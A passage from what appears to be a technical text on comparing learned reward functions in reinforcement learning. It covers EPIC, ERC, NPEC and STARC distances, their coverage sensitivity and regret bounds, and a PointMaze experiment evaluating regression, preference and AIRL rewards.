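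The Sparse and Dense rewards, by contrast, look quite different when drawn on the grid, but their EPIC distance is 0 because Dense is a shaped and rescaled version of Sparse.

### The coverage distribution

EPIC computes the correlation over a set of transitions, weighted by the *coverage distribution*. For Path and Cliff, Gleave and colleagues gave equal weight to every combination of state and action. In larger tasks, they used transitions recorded from a policy, often one that acts at random. EPIC also requires distributions of individual states and actions for canonicalisation, which they took from the same recordings in the larger tasks.

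A transition with no weight cannot affect the EPIC distance. The faulty maze reward from the discussion of retraining is correct except that it gives 0.12 for bumping into the wall at the dead end C. If all the data come from a policy that walks A→B→G, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true one is exactly 0, even though the optimal policy for the faulty reward never reaches the goal.

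Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to provoke this failure in a simulated maze where a point must travel around a wall. Mirage equals the ground-truth reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the ground truth was 0.017 on a random policy's behaviour and 0.00005 on an expert's, both of which rarely visit that spot. On a mixture that switched at random between the two policies during each episode, the distance was 0.397, because the expert's moves took the point around the wall and the random moves then took it off the direct route.

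They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions for this reason. Broad coverage also makes the canonicalisation less sensitive to errors, because each average depends less on any one transition. In a world of 100 states and 4 actions with uniform weights, an error of 1 in the reward of a single transition changes the correction for shaping by at most about the weight of one state times the weight of one action, or 0.01 × ¼ = 0.0025. But putting weight on impossible or irrelevant transitions leaves less for the ones that matter, so uniform coverage of all transitions is not ideal either.

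A small distance can therefore result from either narrow coverage or a good reward, so an EPIC distance means little unless the coverage distribution is reported with it. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that the data may be too sparse to compute the averages used in canonicalisation. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. If rewards are known only for recorded transitions, most of the values needed for those averages are missing. A neural network gives a value for every transition, but its values for transitions far from its training data may be arbitrary.

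### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues had no established method to compare EPIC with, so they devised two. One, *episode return correlation* (ERC), computes the return of each episode in a recorded set under both rewards, then takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. Earlier researchers had drawn scatter plots of such returns, and ERC summarises such a plot in one number.

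Shaping can change the episode return correlation (ERC) distance between two rewards when starting states are random. This distance is based on the correlation between the rewards' returns, which seem natural to compare because a policy's task is to maximise them. If every episode starts in the same state and never ends, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from each return and doesn't change the correlation. Suppose instead that half the episodes start in state X and half in state Y, and let Φ be c at X, −c at Y and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then subtracts c from the returns of episodes that start in X and adds c to the others. When c is large, the starting state accounts for almost all the variation in returns. Two unrelated rewards shaped with this potential then have an ERC distance near 0. If one copy of a reward is shaped with Φ and another with −Φ, the distance between the copies is near 1.

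*Nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC) starts from the average difference between two rewards, raised to a power p and rooted as in the root-mean-square difference. It then searches all the rewards equivalent to R_A for the one closest to R_B. Searching on both sides would be useless, because every reward has equivalent versions scaled down almost to zero, and those are all close together. NPEC therefore holds R_B fixed and divides by the distance from the zero reward to R_B, found by the same search:

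NPEC(R_A, R_B) = min over R ≡ R_A of ‖R − R_B‖ / min over R ≡ 0 of ‖R − R_B‖.

(Strictly, each minimum is a greatest lower bound, which no single reward need attain.) NPEC lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 for equivalent rewards, but it can depend on the order of the two rewards. Suppose there are two states, the agent never leaves the one it is in, and there is no discounting, so shaping has no effect. Let R_A be 0 in one state and 2 in the other, let R_B be 1 in both, and measure distance by the average absolute difference. The rescaling of R_A closest to R_B has values 0 and 1. It is ½ away from R_B, while the zero reward is 1 away, so NPEC is ½. In the other direction, no rescaling of R_B is closer to R_A than the zero reward is, so NPEC is 1.

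The experimental test was PointMass, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere, and another is a shaped version of it. The EPIC distance between equivalent rewards like these was below 0.001. For one such pair, the ERC distance was 0.56 and the NPEC distance was 0.58.

The two failures have different causes. PointMass episodes start in random states, so ERC's error follows from its definition and more data would not remove it. NPEC would be 0 if the search were perfect, but outside small worlds the search requires gradient descent on a neural network that represents Φ. Gradient descent can stop short of the minimum in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio can be too low or too high. On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper, the ratio often exceeded its theoretical maximum of 1.

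The next table gives the resources needed for 25 comparisons among five PointMass rewards. Its last row is an estimate for training three policies on each reward.

| Method | Running time | Steps in the environment | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, fewer samples | 17 seconds | 8,192 | 0.023 |
| EPIC, standard | 6,738 seconds | 65,536 | 0.006 |
| ERC | 1,376 seconds | 6.55 million | 0.016 |
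| NPEC | 29,769 seconds | 75 million | 0.316 |
| Training policies | 14,745 seconds | 75 million | not given |

Elsewhere in the same paper, Gleave and colleagues report 31 hours for the NPEC calculation, compared with a little over 8 hours here. At its standard precision, EPIC takes nearly half as long as training the policies, so most of its speed advantage comes from accepting a wider interval. An interval of 0.023 is narrow enough for most comparisons, and at that precision EPIC is more than 800 times faster than training.

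ERC can detect real similarities that EPIC misses. On Hopper, the EPIC distance between every running reward and every backflip reward is about 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards. The ERC distance is lower when the two rewards favour the same direction of movement. Gleave and colleagues consider ERC attractive in some circumstances, but warn against relying on it alone.

### When no one knows the true reward

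EPIC is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is at most the sum of their distances to any third reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this property when the true reward is hard to query. If a benchmark's designers establish that a proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, then a learned reward 0.10 from the proxy is at most 0.15 from the true reward, and nobody needs to query the true reward again.

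People's judgments can also serve as the reference. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to kneel, do the splits and hold other poses. The reward came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. No ground-truth reward exists for these poses, so people labelled sample states as reaching the goal or not, and the researchers computed the EPIC distance between CLIP's scores and the labels.

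Rocamonde and colleagues found that this distance agreed well with the success of policies trained on the reward. Their measure suits goal-reaching tasks, where a low distance means that the reward separates goal states from other states. Yes-or-no labels don't show which of two failed attempts came closer to the goal, and a new policy may need that information to learn.

### The regret bound

EPIC's main theoretical result connects the distance to behaviour. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for rewards R_A and R_B in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under R_A of following π_B satisfies

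regret ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ × EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of R_A, and K measures coverage. For every transition and time step, K times the transition's weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that π_A or π_B makes that transition at that step. If either policy can make a transition that has zero weight, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no bound. This happens with the faulty maze reward when the data come only from the direct path.

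The theorem holds for any transition dynamics that satisfy this condition, including those of untested environments, for which retraining gives no guarantee. But the condition is easy to violate. The coverage distribution for Path and Cliff contains only successful moves, so the theorem does not bound the regret in the slippery grid, where the agent can slip.

Skalse and colleagues point out that some of Gleave and colleagues' theoretical results fail if canonicalisation and the correlation use different distributions, which Gleave's method allows. The distributions do differ when transitions come from recorded behaviour, because the next state then depends on the current one, whereas canonicalisation draws the two states independently.

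The bound is loose because its proof assumes the worst at each step:

1. The average absolute difference between the two canonicalised rewards, each rescaled to size 1, is at most twice the EPIC distance.
2. A policy's returns under the two rescaled rewards can differ by K/(1 − γ) times that average, as if the policy met the largest errors at every step for ever. This error can count twice, once in the return of each optimal policy, which gives another factor of 2.
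3. Undoing the canonicalisation and rescaling costs up to another factor of 4.

Together these factors make 16. With γ = 0.99 and an EPIC distance of 0.026, about that of the best learned reward in the point maze, the bound is 16 × 0.026 / 0.01 ≈ 42, times K, times the size of the reward. For a reward that is always 1 or −1, the size is 1 and no two policies can differ in return by more than 200. The bound is then uninformative once K reaches 5. Even for a small grid K can be far larger, since uniform weights allow it to reach the number of actions times the square of the number of states. (For continuous tasks such as the point maze, Gleave and colleagues prove a version that assumes smooth rewards and replaces the condition on K with a measure of how far the policies stray from the coverage distribution.)

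In the four-square maze, a distance that sounds small does not guarantee low regret. If the goal is a state where the agent stays and earns nothing more, and every combination of state, action and next state has equal weight, the faulty reward with 0.12 at C is about 0.056 from the ground truth. K is 64 and the size of the true reward is 0.43, so the bound on regret is about 250. The actual regret is 0.9, which is far below the bound but equals the whole return available. The bound would guarantee something in this maze only if the distance were below about 0.0002.

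### Why no distance can bound regret from below everywhere

The reverse guarantee would be that a large distance implies a large regret. Gleave and colleagues show that no distance can provide this in every environment. If an environment moves the agent to a random state whatever action it takes, all policies have the same expected return, so the regret is zero for any pair of rewards, however different. The regret is also zero in the world of x and y, which offers only one action and therefore only one policy, yet the EPIC distance between R and −R is 1.

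A large EPIC distance therefore means that two rewards could lead to different behaviour under some dynamics. Whether they do in a given environment depends on what the agent can control there, so a distance with a lower bound must account for the environment.

### STARC distances

Skalse, Gleave and colleagues developed a family of distances that do so, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC distance canonicalises both rewards, divides each by its size, and measures the difference between the results. Like EPIC's, its canonicalisation removes shaping, but it also removes shifts of reward between chance outcomes. On the slippery floor described earlier, the reward of 1 for reaching B and −4 for slipping averages to zero, so a STARC distance for that floor treats it as equal to no reward. If slips became more frequent, the average would turn negative and the two rewards would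 no longer be equal.

One way to canonicalise, which Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling or VAL, uses any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

The expectation is over the next states S′ that can follow action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from s under π, computed with R. c(R) measures how much better or worse the action is than what π does on average. The world of x and y has only one action, so that action is always average and c(R) is zero for every reward. Every STARC distance is therefore zero, which agrees with the regret.

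With VAL, the faulty maze reward is about 0.35 from the ground truth, compared with 0.056 for EPIC. The VAL figure uses a random policy for π, weights every state and action equally, and is halved to run from 0 to 1. It is larger because VAL accounts for the fact that a reward for staying at C also raises the value of going there.

Skalse and colleagues prove two guarantees for any finite environment. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with policy π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as high. The return lost under R₁ is at most

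U × (best return under R₁ − worst return under R₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where the constant U does not depend on the rewards. Conversely, some such replacement loses at least L times the same range times the distance, for another positive constant L. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and any other distance with both guarantees can differ from it only by bounded factors. The theorems establish that suitable constants exist, which does not make the guarantees tight in practice.

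EPIC has neither guarantee. Skalse and colleagues object that its regret bound is relative to the size of the reward, when it should be relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next state is x or y, and the agent can go left or right. Two rewards both give 100 for arriving in y, but one adds 1 for going left and the other adds 1 for going right. The best policy for each is the worst for the other. The agent cannot influence the coin, but the 100 for arriving in y dominates the correlation, and with uniform weights the EPIC distance is only 0.01. The EPIC bound still holds because it grows with the same 100. VAL averages over the coin toss, which removes its effect and leaves the two rewards exactly opposed.

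Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC can assign a nonzero distance to rewards that rank all policies identically, so it cannot provide a lower bound on regret. This criticism is correct, but part of it concerns a task EPIC was not designed for. EPIC compares rewards without information about the environment where an agent will use them, whereas a STARC distance holds for one environment. Skalse and colleagues reply that an experimenter can use the dynamics of whichever environment matters, which works if the experimenter can at least sample from it.

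They tested how well the distances track regret in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions, using 49,152 pairs of rewards. When all three distances measured size and difference in the same way, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. Using average absolute values instead of squares raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. EPIC's canonicalisation was sensitive to this choice, and its correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination based on the largest single difference. Because the environments and rewards were random, the ranking may not hold for learned rewards, whose errors cluster where data are scarce.

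STARC also takes more computation. VAL requires the values V for every reward it compares, and in a large environment this means training a neural network to estimate them. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this partly defeats the purpose of a direct comparison, which is to avoid such training. Estimating the value of a fixed policy is easier than finding an optimal policy, but the estimates introduce errors.

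These errors were large in Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. Skalse and colleagues compared the ground-truth reward with four hand-written alternatives, on a scale from 0 to 2 where unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart. A randomly shaped version, whose true distance is 0, came out at 0.90. A reward with a second, lesser target came out at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the negated ground truth at 1.71. The order is right. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to noise that can only add to the distance, but that doesn't explain why the estimate for the negated reward is below its true distance of 2. The noise seems to pull all the estimates towards the value for unrelated rewards. An experimenter who measured 0.90 for a learned reward in Reacher could not tell from that alone whether the reward was wrong or merely shaped.

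## Regression, preferences and adversarial IRL compared in one maze

The paper that introduced EPIC describes an experiment that applies all three tests (retraining, transfer and reward distance) to all three learning methods. Gleave and colleagues ran it to find out whether the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicts how well a policy trained on the learned reward will do. They state that their goal was to evaluate distances, not reward learning algorithms, so they did not try to give the methods equal data or tuning. The results are therefore better evidence about the few rewards tested than about how the methods rank.

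### The maze and the four rewards

Fu and colleagues designed the task, PointMaze, which runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agent is a point mass that must travel around a wall to reach a goal. The training and test mazes differ only in the position of the wall. Moving the wall changes the best route but not the goal, so the test maze can reveal whether a learned reward encodes the route instead of the goal. An extreme case is a "memorised" reward that the agent receives only in states an expert visits. A policy trained on it in the training maze will copy the expert, but in the test maze the wall blocks that route.

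A synthetic oracle supplied labels for regression, preferences between five-step segments for preference comparison, and demonstrations for AIRL. Gleave and colleagues trained both state-only and state-action versions of AIRL, giving four learned rewards. Each reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, so differences in network size cannot explain the results.

They then froze each reward and trained new policies on it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. They trained every policy for a million steps, or about 244 batches of 4,096 steps, and repeated the training with nine random seeds. They trained policies on the ground-truth reward in the same way for comparison. Policies for the test maze also started from random values, so only the reward carried over from one maze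 to the other.

All the distances come from behaviour recorded in the training maze. The main coverage distribution mixes a random policy with an expert, as described earlier. The policy has a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step, so each one runs for about 20 steps at a time.

### Distances and returns

The table gives the published results. Returns closer to zero are better. The correlations come from rearranging the Pearson distance formula to ρ = 1 − 2D², where D is the distance, and they apply to the rewards after canonicalisation.

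| Reward | EPIC distance × 1000 | Correlation with the truth | Co-trained policy, training maze | Retrained policies, training maze | Retrained policies, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.04 | 1.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 26.1 | 0.999 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparison | 56.8 | 0.994 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 404 | 0.67 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
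| AIRL, state-action | 894 | −0.60 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

(The distance of the ground truth from itself should be exactly 0, and the 0.04 is a numerical error.)

Regression and preference comparison recovered the true reward almost perfectly, and policies trained on their rewards reached the goal about as efficiently as policies trained on the true reward. In the training maze, the differences in mean return among the three are too small to interpret. The 95 per cent interval for the mean return is −6.04 to −4.46 with the true reward, −6.26 to −4.70 with the regression reward and −5.90 to −5.26 with the preference reward.

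Neither AIRL reward produced a competent policy in either maze. The state-action reward correlates negatively with the ground truth on this coverage distribution, which makes it worse than uninformative. Its distance is about 0.45 from the negated ground truth and 0.89 from the ground truth.

The table supports the claim that distance predicts return, but most of the support comes from the gap between two good rewards and two bad ones. Of the two good rewards, the one further from the true reward earned a higher return in the test maze.

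### A learned reward that beats the true one

In the test maze, policies trained on the preference reward averaged −5.04 (interval −5.22 to −4.88), higher than the −6.59 (interval −7.14 to −5.82) averaged by policies trained on the ground-truth reward. The intervals do not overlap, so chance variation across the nine policy seeds is not an obvious explanation for the difference.

The ground-truth reward determines the score, so no other reward can specify the task better. PPO must therefore have failed to find the best policy for the ground-truth reward within a million steps. It fell short by at least 1.55 on average, nearly a quarter of the return it got. Treating the policies trained on the ground truth as optimal would give the preference reward a regret of −1.55, but regret cannot be negative by definition.

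The preference reward may have been easier to optimise because of its scale, its smoothness or helpful shaping like that in Sapora and colleagues' experiments. Gleave and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. Whichever explanation is right, returns measured this way depend on both how correct a reward is and how easily PPO can optimise it, so a difference of one or two points cannot establish that one reward is more accurate than another.

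### AIRL's good policies and bad rewards

AIRL's co-trained policies did well, scoring −5.43 with the state-only reward and −5.05 with the state-action reward. The second score is slightly better than −5.19, the average over nine runs trained on the true reward. The demonstrations came from the best of nine expert training runs, so a faithful imitator of the expert should beat that average.

New policies trained on the same rewards, once frozen, scored −27.3 and −30.7. Reporting only the co-trained returns would have made AIRL appear to match the other two methods.

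Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the transitions the co-trained policy makes but fail on the different transitions a new policy makes while it learns. This fits how AIRL works, because by the end of training the classifier receives only transitions from the expert and from a policy that resembles it. Early in its training, a new policy visits parts of the maze that neither of them reaches, where the learned reward can take any value.

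The distances for the adversarial IRL rewards give this account limited support. If these rewards were accurate where a skilled policy goes, they should be closest to the true reward when the coverage distribution is the expert's behaviour. On that distribution, the state-only reward is 0.520 from the true reward, which is better than on random behaviour (0.572) but worse than on the mixture. The state-action reward is 0.930 away, its worst result on the three distributions. The expert spends much of its time near the goal, where true rewards may vary little and small errors matter more. That could increase the distances, but the regression reward is only 0.034 from the true reward on the same data.

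The account could still be right if "reasonable" means only good enough to keep a skilled policy performing well. A policy that can already solve the maze needs little guidance from its reward. It may also have learned to solve the maze from earlier versions of the reward, which no longer exist when training ends. In that case, as in McKinney and colleagues' work on preference comparison, the final reward would need to be accurate about very little.

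PPO might be part of the problem. A co-trained policy receives AIRL's full training signal, including the shaping term h and a bonus for varied actions. A retrained policy usually gets only g, which may make the best behaviour harder to learn. The published returns are all ground-truth returns, so they can't be used for the earlier check for a false negative.

Two pieces of evidence nevertheless suggest that the rewards themselves are at fault. EPIC ignores shaping, so the loss of a shaping term cannot account for distances of 0.404 and 0.894. The nine policies trained on the state-only reward in the training maze also agreed so closely that both ends of the interval for their mean round to −27.3. Policies that failed because they lacked a usable signal would probably have varied more. These nine seem to have all learned the same wrong behavior, though they could also have become stuck in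 the same place.

### Nine policies, but one reward

The nine seeds vary only the policy training and all use the same learned reward. The narrow interval therefore shows how reliably PPO gets −27.3 from that reward, but gives no information about what another run of AIRL would have produced.

Each row of the table almost certainly describes one reward model. Gleave and colleagues trained AIRL with five seeds because its results varied so much, and kept the run with the highest ground-truth return. They mention no repeated runs for regression or preference comparison, and according to the caption to their plots of reward quality during training, each point comes from a single seed. The intervals for EPIC distance are consistent with this. For the four learned rewards, they extend less than 1 per cent either side of the mean because they reflect 30 repetitions of the distance calculation.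 Thirty separately trained networks would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

They acknowledge that keeping the best of five runs favours AIRL, but note that AIRL still did worse than the other methods. How much this favours AIRL depends on which policy's return they used to choose the runs. Choosing by the return of retrained policies would favour it directly. If they used the return of the co-trained policy, which every AIRL run produces, the choice may have helped little. The two chosen runs have excellent co-trained policies but useless rewards, and McKinney and colleagues found that selecting by co-trained return could pick out the worst rewards in preference comparison.

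An earlier version of the paper gives some idea of how much the results can move. It reports the same experiment with these figures:

| Reward | EPIC distance × 1000 | Co-trained policy, training maze | Retrained policies, training maze | Retrained policies, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | – | −5.99 | −6.05 |
| Regression | 25.9 | – | −6.99 | −6.51 |
| Preference comparison | 32.9 | – | −6.62 | −7.02 |
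| AIRL, state-only | 395 | −9.44 | −28.5 | −11.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 390 | −6.69 | −6.91 | −28.5 |

In this version, the state-action reward trained good policies in the training maze, with a mean return of −6.91. In the published version, the mean return is −30.7, with an interval of −31.7 to −29.9. The reward's distance from the truth also more than doubled between the versions, from 0.390 to 0.894. New training runs, changed settings or both could be responsible, so the gap in returns doesn't cleanly measure how much AIRL varies from run to run. But the gap is many times wider than the published interval, so that interval doesn't show how AIRL performs in general.

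The earlier version also lacks the preference reward's advantage over the ground truth. In that version, the preference reward scored −7.02 in the test maze and the ground truth scored −6.05. A general advantage for preference-based rewards is therefore unlikely, even if the two published scores reflect something real about one network.

In both versions, regression and preference comparison learned rewards within 0.06 of the true reward, and these trained good policies in both mazes. The AIRL rewards were always at least 0.39 away, and none trained a policy that performed nearly as well in the test maze as those trained on the true reward. State-only AIRL did better in the test maze than state-action AIRL in both versions, as Fu and colleagues intended when they restricted the reward to states. They had reported success with the state-only form in a similar maze.

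### Mirage

The experiment includes a fifth reward, Mirage, the hand-written one with a false goal off the usual route. Policies trained on it scored −30.4 in the training maze and −29.1 in the test maze. The experiment reports no returns for a random policy, so these scores are a useful comparison for AIRL. Policies trained on AIRL's state-action reward did about as badly as those trained on Mirage.

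Retraining showed that Mirage was a poor reward in both mazes, but EPIC showed this only on the mixed coverage distribution. On a random policy's behaviour, Mirage's EPIC distance from the ground truth was 0.017, less than half that of the regression reward, so an experimenter who had used only random behaviour would have chosen Mirage as the best reward in the study. On the expert's behaviour, Mirage's distance was no larger than the numerical error in comparing the ground truth with itself.

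The random-policy distance is imprecise, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.035. Its relative error is about 108 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for the learned rewards. The estimate presumably depends on how many sampled transitions fall near the false goal, and a handful can change it severalfold. A wide interval around a small distance is therefore a reason to collect more varied data, though there is no such sign in the expert's behaviour.

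Retraining exposed the reward's error here because the new policies found the false goal. Had the goal been harder to reach, PPO might have missed it too, and the returns would then have looked excellent. Gleave and colleagues likewise note that any test that treats the reward as a black box can detect errors only on the transitions it visits.

### Seven coverage distributions

Apart from Mirage's, the EPIC distances are fairly stable across the three ordinary coverage distributions. None of the four learned rewards' distances changes by as much as a factor of two, and their order stays the same. The two simpler distances, NPEC and ERC, vary more. For the preference reward, NPEC rises by a factor of about 157, from 0.0085 on random behaviour to 1.333 on the expert's, which is above its theoretical maximum of 1. ERC rises from 0.025 to 0.360.

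Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad distributions:

- *Shuffled*: states, actions and next states drawn independently from a random policy's recordings, so that most transitions are impossible jumps.
- *Noise*: every component of the states and next states drawn from a standard normal distribution, and actions drawn uniformly.
- *Jail*: a random policy confined to a square 0.09 wide, with the goal 0.5 away.
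- *Wrong corner*: a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

The table gives all the EPIC distances, multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Shuffled | Noise | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preference comparison | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state-only | 572 | 520 | 404 | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
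| AIRL, state-action | 776 | 930 | 894 | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The figures show that EPIC's ranking changes under two of the four bad distributions, even with Mirage left out, although the text of the published paper reports only one change. In the jail, regression drops from first place to third, behind preference comparison and state-action AIRL. In the wrong corner, the two AIRL rewards swap places, at 0.669 and 0.710. The intervals around those two numbers are far too narrow for sampling error to explain the swap.

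The discrepancy is small, since swapping two bad rewards would not mislead anyone about which reward to use. But it weakens the case for EPIC over NPEC on this test, because NPEC's ranking changes under the same two distributions. NPEC's changes are more serious, since regression falls to last place in the jail and behind state-only AIRL in the wrong corner. ERC needs complete episodes, which only the jail and the wrong corner provide, and its ranking changes under both.

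In the jail, regression's distance is almost exactly that of an unrelated reward, probably because the true reward hardly varies within such a small square. Suppose that the true reward depends only on position and falls by 1 per unit of distance along a line, and that the learned reward adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.026. Over a stretch 0.5 long, the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.144, so the correlation is 0.144 / √(0.144² + 0.026²) ≈ 0.98 and the distance is about 0.09. Over a stretch 0.09 long, the true reward's standard deviation is only 0.026. The correlation falls to 0.71 and the distance rises to 0.38, even though the errors are the same size.

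In the slides for a talk on the paper, Gleave and colleagues say that, as a rule of thumb, narrow coverage overestimates the similarity of two rewards and broad coverage underestimates it. Mirage fits the rule, since every narrow distribution makes it look perfect. The regression reward in the jail breaks it, because narrow coverage there makes an excellent reward look unrelated to the true reward. Narrow coverage can therefore mislead in either direction, because it hides errors outside the region it covers and magnifies the effect of small errors inside it.

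The noise distribution has the opposite fault. Regression and preference comparison score about 0.4 on it, probably because many of the sampled states are out of distribution for the reward models. Such errors don't matter if no policy can reach those states. The gap between the good and bad rewards shrinks from a factor of at least seven on the mixture to about 1.25, but their order doesn't change.

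Even the mixture omits some transitions that are possible in the test maze. No policy can pass through the wall in the training maze, so behaviour recorded there never crosses the space the wall occupies. In the test maze the wall is elsewhere, and some of that space is open. A learned reward could be wrongly high there without affecting the distances computed from runs in the training maze, and only a policy trained in the test maze could find the error.

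## Transfer to changed environments

The test maze in Gleave and colleagues' experiment differs from the training maze only in the position of a wall. A transfer test can change an environment in several ways:

- the *layout*, when a moved wall blocks a route that used to be open;
- the *dynamics*, when the same action in the same state has a different effect, as on a slippery floor;
- the *body*, when a robot loses the use of a leg;
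- the *starting states*, when episodes begin somewhere else.

Formally, a new layout or body also changes the dynamics, because it alters which state follows a given state and action. New starting states do not change the dynamics. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies from any starting state, so a new starting state can do harm only if it leads the agent to states where the data left the reward undetermined or wrong.

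### Reversed controls

A corridor has three squares and a wall at each end. The agent starts in the middle and has two buttons, "left" and "right". Every step that begins at the goal G earns a reward of 1, the episode never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

```
1  2  G
```

An expert presses right at every step and gets 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. One candidate reward gives 1 for each step at G, and another gives 1 for each press of "right". Both make pressing right the only optimal policy, so retraining in this corridor cannot distinguish them.

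Suppose someone then reverses the controls. An agent trained on the goal reward learns to press left, reaches G and again gets 9. An agent trained on the button reward still presses right, ends up against the wall in square 1 and gets 0.

Potential shaping can produce a reward with the same fault. The best returns available from squares 1, 2 and G are 8.1, 9 and 10. If Φ is set to these values, the shaped goal reward is 0 for pressing right in any square, and −0.81, −1.71 and −0.9 for pressing left in squares 1, 2 and G. A state-action model can store these six numbers because the button determines the next square. After the reversal, the model still gives each button the same reward in each square, so pressing right still has the highest reward.

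A model that takes the next state as input can avoid this. If it computes γΦ(s′) from the square where the agent actually arrives, the extra terms are still potential shaping in the reversed corridor and change no optimal policy. This contradicts Fu and colleagues' theorem that a reward r′(s, a, s′) must depend only on the current state to be correct under all dynamics. In their proof's example, which is much like the corridor, swapping two buttons sends the agent to a bad square for ever. The example rules out rewards attached to actions, but not shaping that depends on the next state.

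### The premises of AIRL's transfer theorem

Fu and colleagues restrict AIRL's reward model to states so that it cannot attach rewards to buttons. Their argument that the result transfers has five premises:

1. The ground-truth reward r(s) depends only on the state.
2. The learned reward g(s) also depends only on the state.
3. The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in each state has one outcome.
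4. The dynamics satisfy the *decomposability condition*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. Every pair of states must be linked.
5. Training has reached its optimum, where f equals the expert's advantage function.

At that optimum, with V(s) as the expert's value function,

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

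Moving the terms in s′ to one side gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)].

The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h must have the same value at every state that can follow s. Decomposability extends this to all states, which makes V − h a constant. The difference between g and r is then a constant too, so g has the same optimal policies as r under any dynamics. (As in the four-square maze, the constant can still do harm if episodes end.)

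The corridor satisfies the decomposability condition, since square 2 leads to 1 and G, and square 1 leads to itself and to 2. A chessboard piece that must move one square up, down or sideways every turn does not satisfy it, because every move changes the square's colour. Let Φ be 0 on white squares and 1 on black ones. Shaping then adds 0.9 to every step from a white square and −1 to every step from a black one, which a state-only reward can express. While the piece has to alternate, the addition from a white square cancels with the discounted addition from the black square that follows, because 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. If a new environment lets the piece stand still, it can collect an extra 0.9 per turn by staying on a white square.

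The assumption that the true reward depends only on state is false for tasks that penalise effort. In a test without transfer, Fu and colleagues gave AIRL 50 demonstrations of HalfCheetah. The policy trained alongside the reward scored 1,839.8 when the reward depended on state and action, but 891.9 when it depended on state alone. The expert scored 1,811.2. The gap between the two reward types was much smaller on their other three tasks. A state-only reward cannot penalise effort directly, but these scores are not enough to establish that this caused the lower result.

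Determinism matters more than Fu and colleagues suggest. They also state a version of the theorem without this premise, for any method that finds a state-only reward with the right optimal policy. The proof requires all the states that can follow s to have the same potential. But when the next state is random, only the average potential of the possible next states affects the agent's choice. In the extreme case, the next state is drawn at random from all states, whatever the agent does. Decomposability holds because every state can lead to every other, but the expert behaves the same way under every state-only reward, so nobody can infer anything about the reward from its behavior.

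Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also criticise the decomposability condition. Their counterexample has three states, two of which the agent can never leave. They replace the condition with

rank(P − I) = n − 1,

where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. This condition fails on the same extreme case. If chance picks every next state with equal probability, the rank is n − 1, but the demonstrations still contain no information about the reward. The derivation goes wrong where it replaces the difference between the learned and true rewards with zero before concluding that this difference is constant.

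The premise that the classifier reaches its optimum is the least realistic, because the classifier would have to be correct even on transitions that neither the expert nor the policy trained alongside it makes.

### The original transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues began with small random environments of 16 states and 4 actions that gave a reward of 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere. They stored the learned reward in a table and calculated policies by value iteration, so neither a neural network nor a failed training run could distort the result. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. After they replaced the transition matrix, the optimal policy for this learned reward was also optimal for the true one. State-action AIRL learned a shaped advantage function instead, and its policy after the change was only slightly better than random.

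The other two tests used simulated bodies, with policies trained by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). They compared AIRL with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and with GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method whose classifier judges whole trajectories instead of single transitions. GAIL does not produce a reward function, so its policy ran unchanged in the new environment. All scores are means over five runs.

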